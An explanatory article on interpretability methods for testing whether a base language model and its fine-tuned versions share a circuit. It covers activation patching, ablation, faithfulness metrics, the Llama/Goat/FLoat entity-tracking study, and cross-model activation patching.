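# Testing whether a base model and its fine-tuned version share a circuit

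## What it means for two checkpoints to share a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a neural network's components, and the connections between them, that carries out a given task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, have described circuits in language models for narrow tasks such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. Much of that work used small models that had gone through only one round of training. The models people use have gone through more, and each round changes the weights and the behaviour. A base checkpoint (a saved set of a model's weights) and a checkpoint trained further from it may therefore use different circuits for the same task. If they share a circuit, an explanation worked out on the base model should carry over to the further-trained one; otherwise, researchers have to start again.

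### The transformer as a graph

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and then converts them into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, consists of several heads working in parallel, each of which copies information from one position to another. Some of a head's weights determine which positions it copies from, and others determine what it copies. The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), is a small ordinary neural network that works on each position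 separately. Heads and MLPs both take their input from the residual stream and add their output back into it. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that is still the field's standard example, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

Components only add to the residual stream, so the input to any component is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier components. This makes the model easy to draw as a graph. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, treat heads and MLPs as nodes and the dependence of a later node on an earlier one as an edge. Each edge is then one term in the sum, which a researcher can change while leaving the others alone. Researchers can also choose how finely to divide the model into nodes. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list studies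 that used whole layers, heads, single neurons or learned features.

The axes of the residual stream have no fixed meaning. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior.

### Base models and further training

A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller set of prompts paired with the desired answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and adjusts the weights to make the answer people preferred more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program or a trained model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can do any of these with fewer resources by freezing the original weights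 and training pairs of thin matrices, whose products are added to selected weight matrices.

These methods normally leave the architecture unchanged. *Weight Patching* (2026), a study of base models and their fine-tuned versions, therefore writes the whole effect of training as a difference of parameters, $\Delta\theta = \theta_{\text{sft}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$. Every head in the base model has a counterpart at the same layer and head index in the fine-tuned model, but the counterpart may not do the same job.

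### Activation patching, worked through

To find out what a component contributes, researchers replace its output and measure how the model's predictions change. The standard test case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The main measure was the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

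Activation patching needs a second, corrupted sentence. Change the second "John" to "Mary" and the right answer becomes "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set the procedure out as three runs: one on the clean sentence, saving the activations; one on the corrupted sentence; and one more on the corrupted sentence, with a single activation overwritten by its saved clean value. Take invented round numbers. The difference "Mary minus John" is +3.5 on the clean sentence and −3.5 on the corrupted one, and overwriting one head's output lifts it from −3.5 to −2.8. The normalised effect is

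$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{-2.8 + 3.5}{3.5 + 3.5} = 0.1$$

This restoring patch recovers a tenth of the gap. A corrupting patch does the reverse, overwriting the same head with its corrupted value during a run on the clean sentence. Suppose this lowers the difference from +3.5 to −0.7, a drop of 4.2 out of 7, or 0.6 of the gap. On the same two sentences, the head then looks minor under the restoring patch but central under the corrupting one.

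Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain such gaps with logic gates. If a later component needs both head A and head B (an AND), restoring A alone doesn't recover the behaviour because B is still corrupted, while corrupting either head breaks it. If either head is enough (an OR), restoring one recovers the behaviour and corrupting one leaves it intact. A restoring patch therefore tests whether an activation is sufficient, and a corrupting patch tests whether it is necessary. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, presents the restoring direction and takes an unchanged output to mean that the information is elsewhere. That inference fails in an AND arrangement, where restoring a head that carries needed information doesn't change the output if the other head is still corrupted.

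The choice of corrupted input matters too. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a name or landmark for a similar one with adding random noise to the token's vector. When they traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as swaps did. On the name task, noise made one helpful head look harmful under some measures. They recommend swaps because these keep the model on familiar kinds of input. They also recommend measuring the logit difference, because probabilities can miss components that work against the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the logit difference can mislead as well, since a patch that simply damages the model can lower the wrong answer's score and so look like a partial success. Patching also can't detect what the two inputs have in common. For example, swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a question about which country they lead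 will not reveal the components that identify the answer as a country.

Cross-model activation patching keeps this arithmetic and takes the replacement value from another checkpoint given the same input.

### Ablation, paths and faithfulness

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over some set of inputs, and resample ablation with its output on a different input, which amounts to a corrupting patch. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists a further variant, optimal ablation, which uses the constant that least damages the model's predictions. Wang and colleagues preferred mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average output as a sort of built-in offset. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which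 preserves information about the grammar and where a name belongs but removes information about which name occurred twice.

The choice of ablation value can change the result substantially. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept one set of circuits and ablated everything else, which preserved 33% of predictions with zeros and 3% with resampled values. Zeros make the circuit look better than it is because they also remove the components that push against the right answer.

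Patching a node affects everything downstream of it. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which sends the changed value only to chosen receivers. It can distinguish a head that acts on the output directly from one that acts through a second head, which patching whole nodes cannot do. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of paths from input to output by giving each path its own copy of the input. The paper tested it on induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. In a two-layer model, the textbook account of how these heads get their inputs explained 28% of their effect, and adding a handful of paths raised that to 49%.

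Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they ablate everything outside it and ask how much of the behaviour is left. That is faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the measure (here the logit difference), $C$ the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the model. They also observe that people use the word for two different aims, finding the parts that make the model good at the task and finding every part that affects it, including the harmful ones, and they score the two separately.

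Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads reached 87% of the full model's logit difference, without the empty-model correction. That score depends on how the ablation is done. Miller and colleagues re-evaluated the same circuit, varying whether they ablated nodes or edges, whether they used means or resampled values, and whether they respected the original circuit's token positions. The scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. They also examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, in which one edge carries only information about token positions. The edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact. A circuit is therefore defined by both a task and an ablation procedure, and comparing two checkpoints makes sense only if the procedure is the same for both.

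A circuit can also have high faithfulness but match the model poorly on individual inputs. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), the hand-found circuit for the name task scored 0.956 under mean ablation but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. This is a problem for comparing checkpoints because further training may well change which errors a model makes. Wang and colleagues had themselves tested the circuit's completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still agreed. They agreed when the heads were chosen at random, but a deliberate search found sets of heads for which they differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

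### Four claims under one name

"These checkpoints share a circuit" can mean at least four things.

- The same components matter. Ablate or patch the heads and MLPs of each checkpoint, and the same ones turn out to affect the task.
- The components connect in the same way. This is a claim about edges, which researchers usually test by scoring every edge in both checkpoints and measuring the overlap.
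- The checkpoints compute the same intermediate variables, such as "which name occurred twice". Here the subject is the algorithm, and the usual test is the interchange intervention, which sets a variable to its value on another input and compares the result with the algorithm's prediction.
- One checkpoint's internal states work inside the other. Cross-model patching tests this directly.

An invented model shows how they can differ. It has two layers, no normalisation, and completes "The Louvre is in the country of" with "France". A head in layer 1 copies the landmark to the last position. The layer 1 MLP converts the landmark to its city, Paris, and the layer 2 MLP converts the city to its country. The example includes four fine-tuned versions of this model, all of which give the same answer as the base model on every test prompt.

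In one version, a neighbouring head does the copying instead and adds exactly the same vector to the residual stream. In another, the layer 2 MLP depends on both the city and the landmark, which it gets directly from the head. A third has the same components and connections as the base model, but its layer 1 MLP writes the local language instead of the city, and its layer 2 MLP maps French to France. The last version is the base model with its residual stream rotated.

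| Fine-tuned version | Same components | Same connections | Same variables | Base model's stream works after layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another head does the copying | no | no | yes | yes |
| Extra connection | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Language in place of city | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rotated stream | yes | yes | yes | no |

The language version passes only because the test landmarks all lie in France, Italy and Japan. Ask it about a statue in Rio de Janeiro and it goes through Portuguese to Portugal, where the base model answers Brazil. A comparison of nodes and edges on the original prompts would give no warning. Patching the whole stream would give one after layer 1, but not after layer 2: by then the base model's stream already contains "France", and any checkpoint that encodes its answers in the same way can use it. So states can transfer even where the variables differ, and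 a successful transfer counts only for the layer at which it took place. (Ordinary fine-tuning has no evident reason to rotate the whole stream. That row marks a limit of principle.)

Real models show some of the same gaps. The gap between components and connections can be large. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in models of 410 million parameters and up, keeping the selected nodes with all their outgoing edges and zeroing the rest preserved 35–90% accuracy, while keeping only the selected edges preserved at most 0.5%. Getting from connections to variables takes a different kind of experiment because, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues put it, localisation concerns which parts matter and not what they compute. Wang and colleagues ran one because they suspected that certain early heads pass on the position of the repeated name and not the name itself. They patched those heads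 from sentences that differed in only one of the two. Changing the position produced at least 88% of the drop they got from patching the next heads in the chain, while changing the name produced less than 8%. A similar test on the invented model would separate city from language.

Models that perform a task about equally well can still rely on different components. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer on the name task. They found three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of five models with the same architecture, trained by one recipe from different random seeds. All six models are between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. Separately trained models are only an analogy for a base model and its fine-tune, but He and colleagues also followed one language model through the second half of its training. At a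 stricter threshold, its count went from two heads to three and back to two. The circuit may have changed while the model's behavior stayed steady, but the count could also change with hardly any change in the weights if a pair of heads was close to the threshold.

The list of components can also grow while the algorithm stays the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite earlier work in which larger Pythia models used more components than smaller ones to do the name task in the same way. Their own score for shared algorithms, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. However, in the experiments of *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), several different circuits reproduced one network's behaviour, and several algorithms fitted the same network.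 Two checkpoints can therefore yield different circuits because the search happened to find different ones, rather than because the models differ.

Most researchers who compare checkpoints run more than one kind of test. When the results conflict, they disagree about which result should decide whether two checkpoints share a circuit. Someone who wants to reuse a monitor built on the base model's activations needs the internal states to carry over but can accept a new connection. The variables matter more to someone predicting what the fine-tuned model will answer about Rio. Other researchers would look first at the weights, since those are what training changed.

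## The entity-tracking study: three tests on one base model and its fine-tunes

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) ran three kinds of test on one base model and three models fine-tuned from it. They first checked whether the same attention heads matter in all four models, then what information those heads carry. Finally, they moved head outputs from the fine-tuned models into the base model, a new method they named cross-model activation patching. They concluded that fine-tuning strengthens a mechanism the base model already has, though several figures in their appendices complicate this.

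### The boxes task

The task tests entity tracking, which here means remembering which object is in which box. A prompt gives the locations of seven objects in clauses like "the apple is in Box F" and ends with "Box F contains the". The model should continue with "apple". The box labels are random letters, every object is a single token and nothing moves between boxes. Prakash and colleagues adapted the task from an earlier dataset that put the box first ("Box F contains the apple"). They reversed the order so that a model couldn't find the answer just by looking for the longest matching stretch of text. Picking one of the seven objects at random would be right 14% of the time.

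The base model is Llama-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta. Vicuna-7B is Llama fine-tuned on conversations that chatbot users shared. Goat-7B is Llama fine-tuned on synthetic arithmetic problems using LoRA (Liu and Low, 2023, *Goat*). Prakash and colleagues repeated the arithmetic training without LoRA, updating all the weights, to produce FLoat-7B. Arithmetic has no obvious connection with boxes, yet both arithmetic models got 82% of the prompts right, against 66% for Llama and 67% for Vicuna. The study set out to explain this 16-point gain over Llama.

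Arithmetic training seems to have helped FLoat with the reversed sentences but not with tracking boxes in general. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, compared Llama and FLoat on the original version of the task, which puts the box first, gives two worked examples in the prompt, and includes instructions that move objects around. When no instruction affected the box in question, FLoat scored 89% and Llama 98%. When at least one did, FLoat scored 5.9% and Llama 4.3%, and neither beat a random baseline. Kim and colleagues warn that their figures are not comparable with those for the modified task.

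### Llama's circuit in the other three models

To find Llama's circuit, Prakash and colleagues used path patching on 300 prompts. They took the replacement values from prompts with different objects, labels and query, and scored each path by the relative change in the probability of the right answer:

$$\frac{p_{\text{patch}} - p_{\text{org}}}{p_{\text{org}}}$$

The researchers began with the heads that affect the output directly, kept those with the most negative scores, and worked backward through the model. This gave four groups of heads, whose names come from the second test. On a prompt ending "Box F contains the", the Structure Readers gather information about the clause containing the first "F" at that token. The Position Detectors read this information at the second "F", and the Position Transmitters move it to the last token. There the Value Fetchers use it to locate the "apple"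 token and copy "apple" from it.

Path patching ranks heads but doesn't determine how many to keep. Prakash and colleagues kept 90 and then removed those that added less than 1% to the circuit's accuracy, which left 72. These are heads at particular token positions, so head 23 of layer 11, active at three positions, counts three times. The conference slides for *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* give the total number of such nodes as 55,296. All the MLPs stay in place, so the circuit describes only how information moves between tokens.

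The first test keeps these 72 heads in each fine-tuned model and mean-ablates the rest. Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's, with no correction for what an empty circuit would score.

| Model | Further training | Full model | Llama's circuit | Random circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% | 0% | 0.97 |
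| Goat-7B | arithmetic, LoRA | 82% | 73% | 1% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 1% | 0.88 |

In Vicuna the match is nearly complete. The scores for the two arithmetic models, Goat and FLoat, are less impressive than they look, because if Llama's circuit worked no better in Goat than in Llama, it would still get 66% of prompts right, for a faithfulness of 0.80. Arithmetic training added 16 points of accuracy, and Llama's circuit accounts for seven of them in Goat and six in FLoat.

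Prakash and colleagues then searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat from scratch. Each search found a circuit of 175 heads, in the same four groups at the same token positions and in similar layers. The circuits had faithfulness of 0.99 and 1.00 in their own models. The paper describes them as roughly containing Llama's circuit, but each includes only 54 of Llama's 72 heads when heads are matched by group. Most of the missing heads are Value Fetchers. Five of the 13 Value Fetchers missing from Goat's list are among its Position Transmitters, which work at the same token. They may have changed roles, or small changes in their scores may have moved them from one list to the other.

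*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* therefore concludes that the models use "primarily the same circuit". The abstract on the conference website omits "primarily", but the overlap doesn't justify that stronger claim.

### What the heads carry

Two models could rely on the same heads for different purposes. To check for this, Prakash and colleagues used desiderata-based component masking, a method from Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*. A desideratum is a set of triples, each made up of an original prompt, an alternate prompt and a target answer. The target is the answer the model should give if the researcher takes certain components' activations from the alternate prompt and patches them into the original run. Every candidate component gets a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and its output during the original run becomes

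$$w \cdot v + (1 - w) \cdot v_a$$

where $v$ is its ordinary value and $v_a$ its value on the alternate prompt. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together to make the target answer more likely, while a penalty discourages patching more components than necessary. Rounding each weight to 0 or 1 then leaves a list of components to patch. Because the weights change together, the method can find heads that only have an effect as a set.

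The result depends on which triples the researcher thinks of. Davies and colleagues looked for the components in a larger Llama model that fetch a variable's value in a short arithmetic problem. When they required only that patching in a different value should change the answer, the method picked ten late MLPs. These probably write the finished answer, because patching them also changed the output when the two prompts differed in the operation. When they also required that patching from a prompt with a different operation should leave the answer unchanged, the method picked nine heads, mostly in the middle of the model, and one MLP.

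Prakash and colleagues wrote three desiderata. Suppose the original prompt puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. (Their real prompts had seven boxes.) The alternate prompt puts a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C. Without patching, the answer is "document". The alternate prompt's question varies with the desideratum:

| Information to detect | Box in the alternate question | Answer if the patched heads carry it |
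|---|---|---|
| Object | B, which holds the cup | cup |
| Label | Y, which is not among the alternate boxes | pot |
| Position | C, the third box | cross |

The researchers trained a separate mask for each desideratum within each group of heads. All of Llama's Value Fetchers carried the object, while most heads in the two middle groups carried its position. The Structure Readers, which are named for where they attend, responded to none of the three desiderata. Patching the same heads in the fine-tuned models on new prompts gave the same pattern. The Value Fetchers had improved in all three fine-tuned models, and Goat's were about 20% better than Llama's.

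Prakash and colleagues repeated the masking on the larger circuits. The table shows how many heads in each group the masks selected for the group's main role.

| Group | Main role | Llama | Goat | FLoat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Fetchers | object | 40 of 40 | 56 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| Position Transmitters | position | 5 of 7 | 15 of 28 | 13 of 29 |
| Position Detectors | position | 14 of 20 | 18 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
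| Structure Readers | unknown | 0 of 5 | 0 of 39 | 0 of 38 |

The counts only partly support the paper's conclusion that the additional heads do exactly what the old ones did. The masks identified a role for 59 of Llama's 72 heads, but for only 89 of Goat's 175 and 95 of FLoat's. Many of the remaining heads are Structure Readers, the group that grew most and the one nobody has explained. The experiment can't rule out that some unselected heads do something new, though the mask may also have left them out because the penalty discourages including heads that add little.

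"Position" is only a partial description too. In a follow-up, Prakash and colleagues patched Llama's Position Transmitters from prompts with different layouts. The model gave the intended answer only 34–38% of the time when these prompts had irrelevant text at the start or end, or extra words between object and box. The rate fell to 25% with an extra clause about a box at the start, and to 20% when additional boxes were mentioned before the right one. They suggest that the model counts object–box pairs from the beginning and also tracks how each object relates to its box.

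Later work found that position is one of several mechanisms models use to track entities. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine newer models on lists of up to 20 groups of items. Position worked well near the beginning and end of a list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of one model's behaviour. The models also used the item in the question to find its partner (the lexical mechanism) and a direct pointer to the answer (the reflexive mechanism). A causal model combining all three mechanisms reached 95% agreement with the language models' predictions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the 2024 study's positional account as having low faithfulness.

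The direct pointer is a particular problem for the boxes study because the reversed prompts put the object, which is the answer, before the box label used in the question. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a model needs a direct pointer for this order, since information can't flow backwards from the label to the object. Patching a pointer into a prompt has no effect if the prompt lacks the object it points to, as in the 2024 study's object and position triples. The label triples ask about a box that the alternate prompt never filled, so there is nothing to point to. If arithmetic training had strengthened a pointer in Goat, none of the three desiderata would have isolated it. Whether Llama-7B uses one is unknown, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied later models.

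### Moving the fine-tuned heads into Llama

For the third test, Prakash and colleagues ran Llama and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt and overwrote selected head outputs in Llama with those from the fine-tuned model. Llama was the receiver, the model that runs, and Goat or FLoat was the donor. The transfer fraction, the share of the gap between them that a patch closes, is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{patched}} - 0.66}{0.82 - 0.66}$$

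Patching the Value Fetchers alone brought Llama up to the fine-tuned models' accuracy, a transfer fraction of about 1. Patching the Position Transmitters closed part of the gap.

This could have failed, because the fine-tuned models might have encoded the same information in other directions or at another scale. The Position Transmitter result is more informative than the Value Fetcher result. Position Transmitters pass on a location, which Llama's later heads must still use to find the object, and those heads did so more accurately with the fine-tuned signal. Value Fetchers write the answer itself, so their output can correct Llama's answer regardless of how the donor model computed it.

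Prakash and colleagues took the heads for the patch from the fine-tuned models' circuits. They used the Value Fetchers that the mask had selected, 56 for Goat and 60 for FLoat. At most 27 of the heads in each set belong to Llama's own group, so more than half of the heads in each successful patch lie outside the mechanism that fine-tuning is supposed to have enhanced. Prakash and colleagues suspect that both the additional heads and improvements in the shared ones contributed. Patching only Llama's original 40 heads would have helped to separate the two, but they don't report that experiment.

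### How much did fine-tuning add?

Goat's and FLoat's circuits each have 103 more heads than Llama's. Prakash and colleagues write that fine-tuning inserts additional components into the circuit, which fits poorly with their title, "Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms". These heads all existed in Llama already, so "additional" can only mean that they have begun to matter for this task.

Even that is uncertain, because the searches kept 90 heads before pruning in Llama but 200 in Goat and FLoat. Llama's list had room for only five Structure Readers, all of which survived pruning, while Goat's had room for 40, of which 39 survived. The procedure could not have returned more than 90 heads for Llama, however many it really uses. Two obvious checks would be to start from 200 heads in Llama and to measure how well Goat does with its own best 72, but the paper reports neither.

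Running Goat's 175-head circuit inside Llama raises accuracy to 77%, from 66% for the full model, so the larger set of heads was already useful before any arithmetic training. Prakash and colleagues suggest that some of the heads outside the circuit make the right answer less likely, and that averaging out their contribution helps. If so, part of the benefit of Goat's training may have come from reducing this interference rather than from improving or enlarging the circuit. With Goat's circuit in both models, Goat leads Llama by only four points, down from 16 for the full models. With FLoat's circuit, however, Llama reaches 69% and FLoat 82%, so most of the gap remains.

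Llama's 72-head circuit also leaves out some heads that can do the task. After Prakash and colleagues removed all 40 Value Fetchers from the full model, it still got 19% of prompts right, while the circuit without them got none. Some of the remaining heads may be backups that become active only when others are missing. Either way, Llama could do some of the task outside the circuit, and fine-tuning could have used this capacity without developing new mechanisms.

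In GPT-2 small, the old heads clearly account for most of the gain from fine-tuning. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned the model on the name task and searched for the circuit again at several points. They also found stronger versions of existing heads along with new heads in old roles, including a former backup that became a main name-copying head. After three passes through the data, the new circuit had a logit difference of 11.5, and the original circuit's heads fell short of that by 2.2. After 100 passes, the new circuit's logit difference was 26.7 and the shortfall was 0.4. In Goat, the heads outside Llama's circuit contribute much more to the improvement, though the two studies use different measures, and Chhabra and colleagues trained directly on the task they tested.

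The 2024 results therefore support a weaker claim than the paper's title. Llama's circuit still works in all three fine-tuned models, and it works better in the two arithmetic models than in Llama. The fine-tuned models' position signals are similar enough to Llama's that Llama can use them. But the original circuit alone produces less than half of the gain, and the study doesn't establish how much of the rest comes from heads that began contributing during training, heads that the first search missed, and the removal of interference.

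Prakash and colleagues acknowledge the other main limit, which is that they studied only one task in three fine-tuned models. Finding out whether mechanisms usually survive fine-tuning in this way would take more tasks and more models. Llama could also already do this task fairly well before fine-tuning. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025), an arithmetic study that some read as contradicting this one, deliberately chose tasks on which fine-tuning brings large gains.

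More recent studies cover other behaviours. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied models that abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. They found that the heads responsible exist before alignment training, which changes when and how strongly the models use them. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, tested 12 fine-tuned behaviours in each of three models. They moved stored keys and values, which later tokens use to read from earlier ones through attention, between each fine-tuned model and its base model. Habits such as always answering in German generally carried over to the base model, but trained skills such as extracting structured records mostly didn't. Better entity tracking is also a skill, but the boxes result is compatible with this finding. The patches that raised Llama's accuracy replaced head outputs at the last token,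 and the stored keys and values don't include those outputs.

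## The view that moving activations between models is the decisive test

Of the three tests in the entity-tracking study, only the last combined two models in a single run, by moving activations from one into the other. The other two tests describe how each model works, and a researcher then has to decide whether the descriptions match, a step that moving activations avoids. Both models get the same prompt and started from the same weights, so if one model's answer changes when it receives the other's activations, the cause is something that training did to those activations. On this view, a base model and its fine-tune share a circuit to the extent that parts of one still work inside the other.

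The main advantage of moving activations between models is that it provides causal evidence. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used both these transplants and probes (simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations) to study how further training changes models' judgements. Its main claim rests on the transplants, because a probe can find information that the model never uses.

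The test also needs very little theory. Researchers don't have to name the intermediate variables, as Prakash and colleagues did with object, label and position, or design a corrupted prompt that removes exactly the right information. They also don't have to decide how many heads belong to each circuit, a decision that made it hard to compare Llama's 72 heads with Goat's 175. As Loos and Eberle point out, patching between two copies of the same model changes nothing, so the method's noise floor is zero apart from rounding.

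A drawback of transplanting activations between models is that it carries over every difference at the chosen site. In ordinary patching, a researcher can pick two prompts that differ only in one name. Training changes many things at once, and a researcher can't tell from a patch which of those changes matter for the task.

### The procedure

The question for a cross-model patch, as *Weight Patching* defines it, is whether the trained model's activation is enough to restore the trained behaviour in the base model. The steps are:

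1. Give both models the same tokens, including any system prompt and chat template, so that every position in one run has a counterpart in the other.
2. Run the donor and save its activation at the chosen site.
3. Run the receiver and overwrite its activation at that site with the saved one. Everything downstream runs as usual on the receiver's weights.
4. Score the patched receiver, and score both models without a patch.

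The transfer fraction works with any score $m$:

$$T = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{receiver}}}{m_{\text{donor}} - m_{\text{receiver}}}$$

One of Laubrock's experiments provides a worked example. The task is to judge whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. The score is $d'$, which measures how well the model's preference for "True" over "False" separates true statements from false ones. Zero is chance, and a negative value means that the model tends to rank them the wrong way round. OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 0.34 as a base model and 3.09 after supervised fine-tuning. Laubrock replaced the base model's residual stream after layer 12, only at the tokens of the statement, with the fine-tuned model's. The score rose to 2.59, so

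$$T = \frac{2.59 - 0.34}{3.09 - 0.34} = 0.82$$

The fraction is unstable when the gap between the models is small, because a small error in the patched score is then a large part of the gap. It is also misleading when one model is at the maximum score, since minor damage to that model won't lower its score.

The site can be anything that both models compute. Prakash and colleagues chose the outputs of individual heads, and Loos and Eberle the stored keys and values. Other studies replace the whole residual stream after one layer, at all positions or some of them. A patch can also be narrower than a single vector. If $P$ projects onto a few chosen directions, the patch

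$$h_{\text{receiver}} \leftarrow P\,h_{\text{donor}} + (I - P)\,h_{\text{receiver}}$$

moves the donor's values along those directions and leaves the rest alone. It is even possible to transplant a head's attention pattern without the content it copies.

### Why both directions matter

Most transplants move activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model. Loos and Eberle compare this direction to a restoring patch and the reverse to a corrupting patch, and the two directions can give different results for the same reasons these patches can within a single model.

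Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, shows how far apart they can be. On the negated statements, the trained model's states at the statement tokens closed at most 19% of the base model's gap. Yet putting the base model's states at those tokens into the trained model at layer 11 cut its score from 3.42 to 0.09, removing nearly all of the improvement. This is what one would expect from an AND arrangement, in which the improvement needs the changed statement states and something else that training changed. A study that ran only the first direction would have concluded that the statement tokens hardly matter. (The base model put only 19% of its probability on "True" and "False" combined, so its own score is less reliable than the others.)

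Activations can also be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary for it. Loos and Eberle trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German whatever the language of the question. With LoRA, the fine-tuned model's stored keys and values made the base model answer in German 78–97% of the time at every learning rate in their main comparison. The result of the reverse patch depended on the learning rate. At $10^{-5}$ or below, the fine-tuned model stopped answering in German when given the base model's keys and values. At $10^{-4}$, 64% of its answers were still in German, and at $2 \times 10^{-4}$, 86%. Training at these higher rates had also changed how the model generates its answer, so either change alone was enough to make most answers German.

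After full fine-tuning at a high learning rate ($3 \times 10^{-5}$), the model still answered in German 97% of the time when given the base model's keys and values. When the base model was given the fine-tuned model's keys and values, it answered in German only 21% of the time. All three models learned to answer in German, but according to the transplants, the behaviour lies in prompt processing for the first, in both prompt processing and answer generation for the second, and mostly in answer generation for the third. Each result applies to one pair of checkpoints and can change when the same behaviour is trained with a different recipe.

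### Transfers that can't fail

Suppose a researcher replaces the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at every position. Let $E$ be the step that turns tokens into vectors, $F_i$ layer $i$ of $L$, and $U$ the final normalisation and output layer, with $D$ or $R$ to show whether the weights are the donor's or the receiver's. The patched run computes

$$U^R F^R_L \cdots F^R_{\ell+1}\left(F^D_\ell \cdots F^D_1 E^D(x)\right)$$

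Later layers read only from the residual stream, so nothing the receiver computed in its first $\ell$ layers affects the output. The patched run is equivalent to running a new model with the donor's lower layers and the receiver's upper layers. Joining models this way is called stitching, and Laubrock therefore treats stitching and patching as two views of one family of interventions rather than independent tests.

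At $\ell = L$, the only part of the receiver left is $U^R$. If training didn't change the final normalisation or the output layer, the patched run gives exactly the donor's output and $T = 1$. This would be true of any two models that share those parts, even if their circuits had nothing in common. If training changed only the lower layers, transfer is guaranteed to succeed from the last changed layer onwards. The endpoint of a curve showing transfer rising with depth is therefore fixed in advance, and the experiment can only reveal where the curve rises.

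The architecture also determines how much transfer some choices of token position produce. After the last layer, no more information moves between tokens, and the next word depends only on the residual stream at the final position. Replacing the activations there gives full transfer, even if those at every other position, which have no effect by then, are left alone. So if a study finds that the tokens of a text stop affecting the prediction in late layers, part of that finding follows from the architecture.

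Laubrock's results mostly fit the derivation. The stitched model's $d'$ was within 0.05 of the expected parent's in 15 of 16 checks at the bottom and top of the network, and within 0.12 in the other. The shortfall was larger in Apertus 1.5 8B, an open Swiss model, on a different task. Replacing the fine-tuned model's stream with the base model's at all positions closed only 60–87% of the gap in layers 24 to 32. Laubrock notes that the two checkpoints have different final normalisations and output layers, which the patch leaves in place.

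The derivation also raises a question about *Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025), which compares Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset of human preferences. The paper measures the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Replacing the base model's hidden states with the tuned model's, one layer at a time, changed this difference most around layer 8 of 16 and little in the early and late layers. Replacing the tuned model's hidden states with the base model's had little effect. Chaudhury concludes that preference training acts through a bottleneck in the middle of the network.

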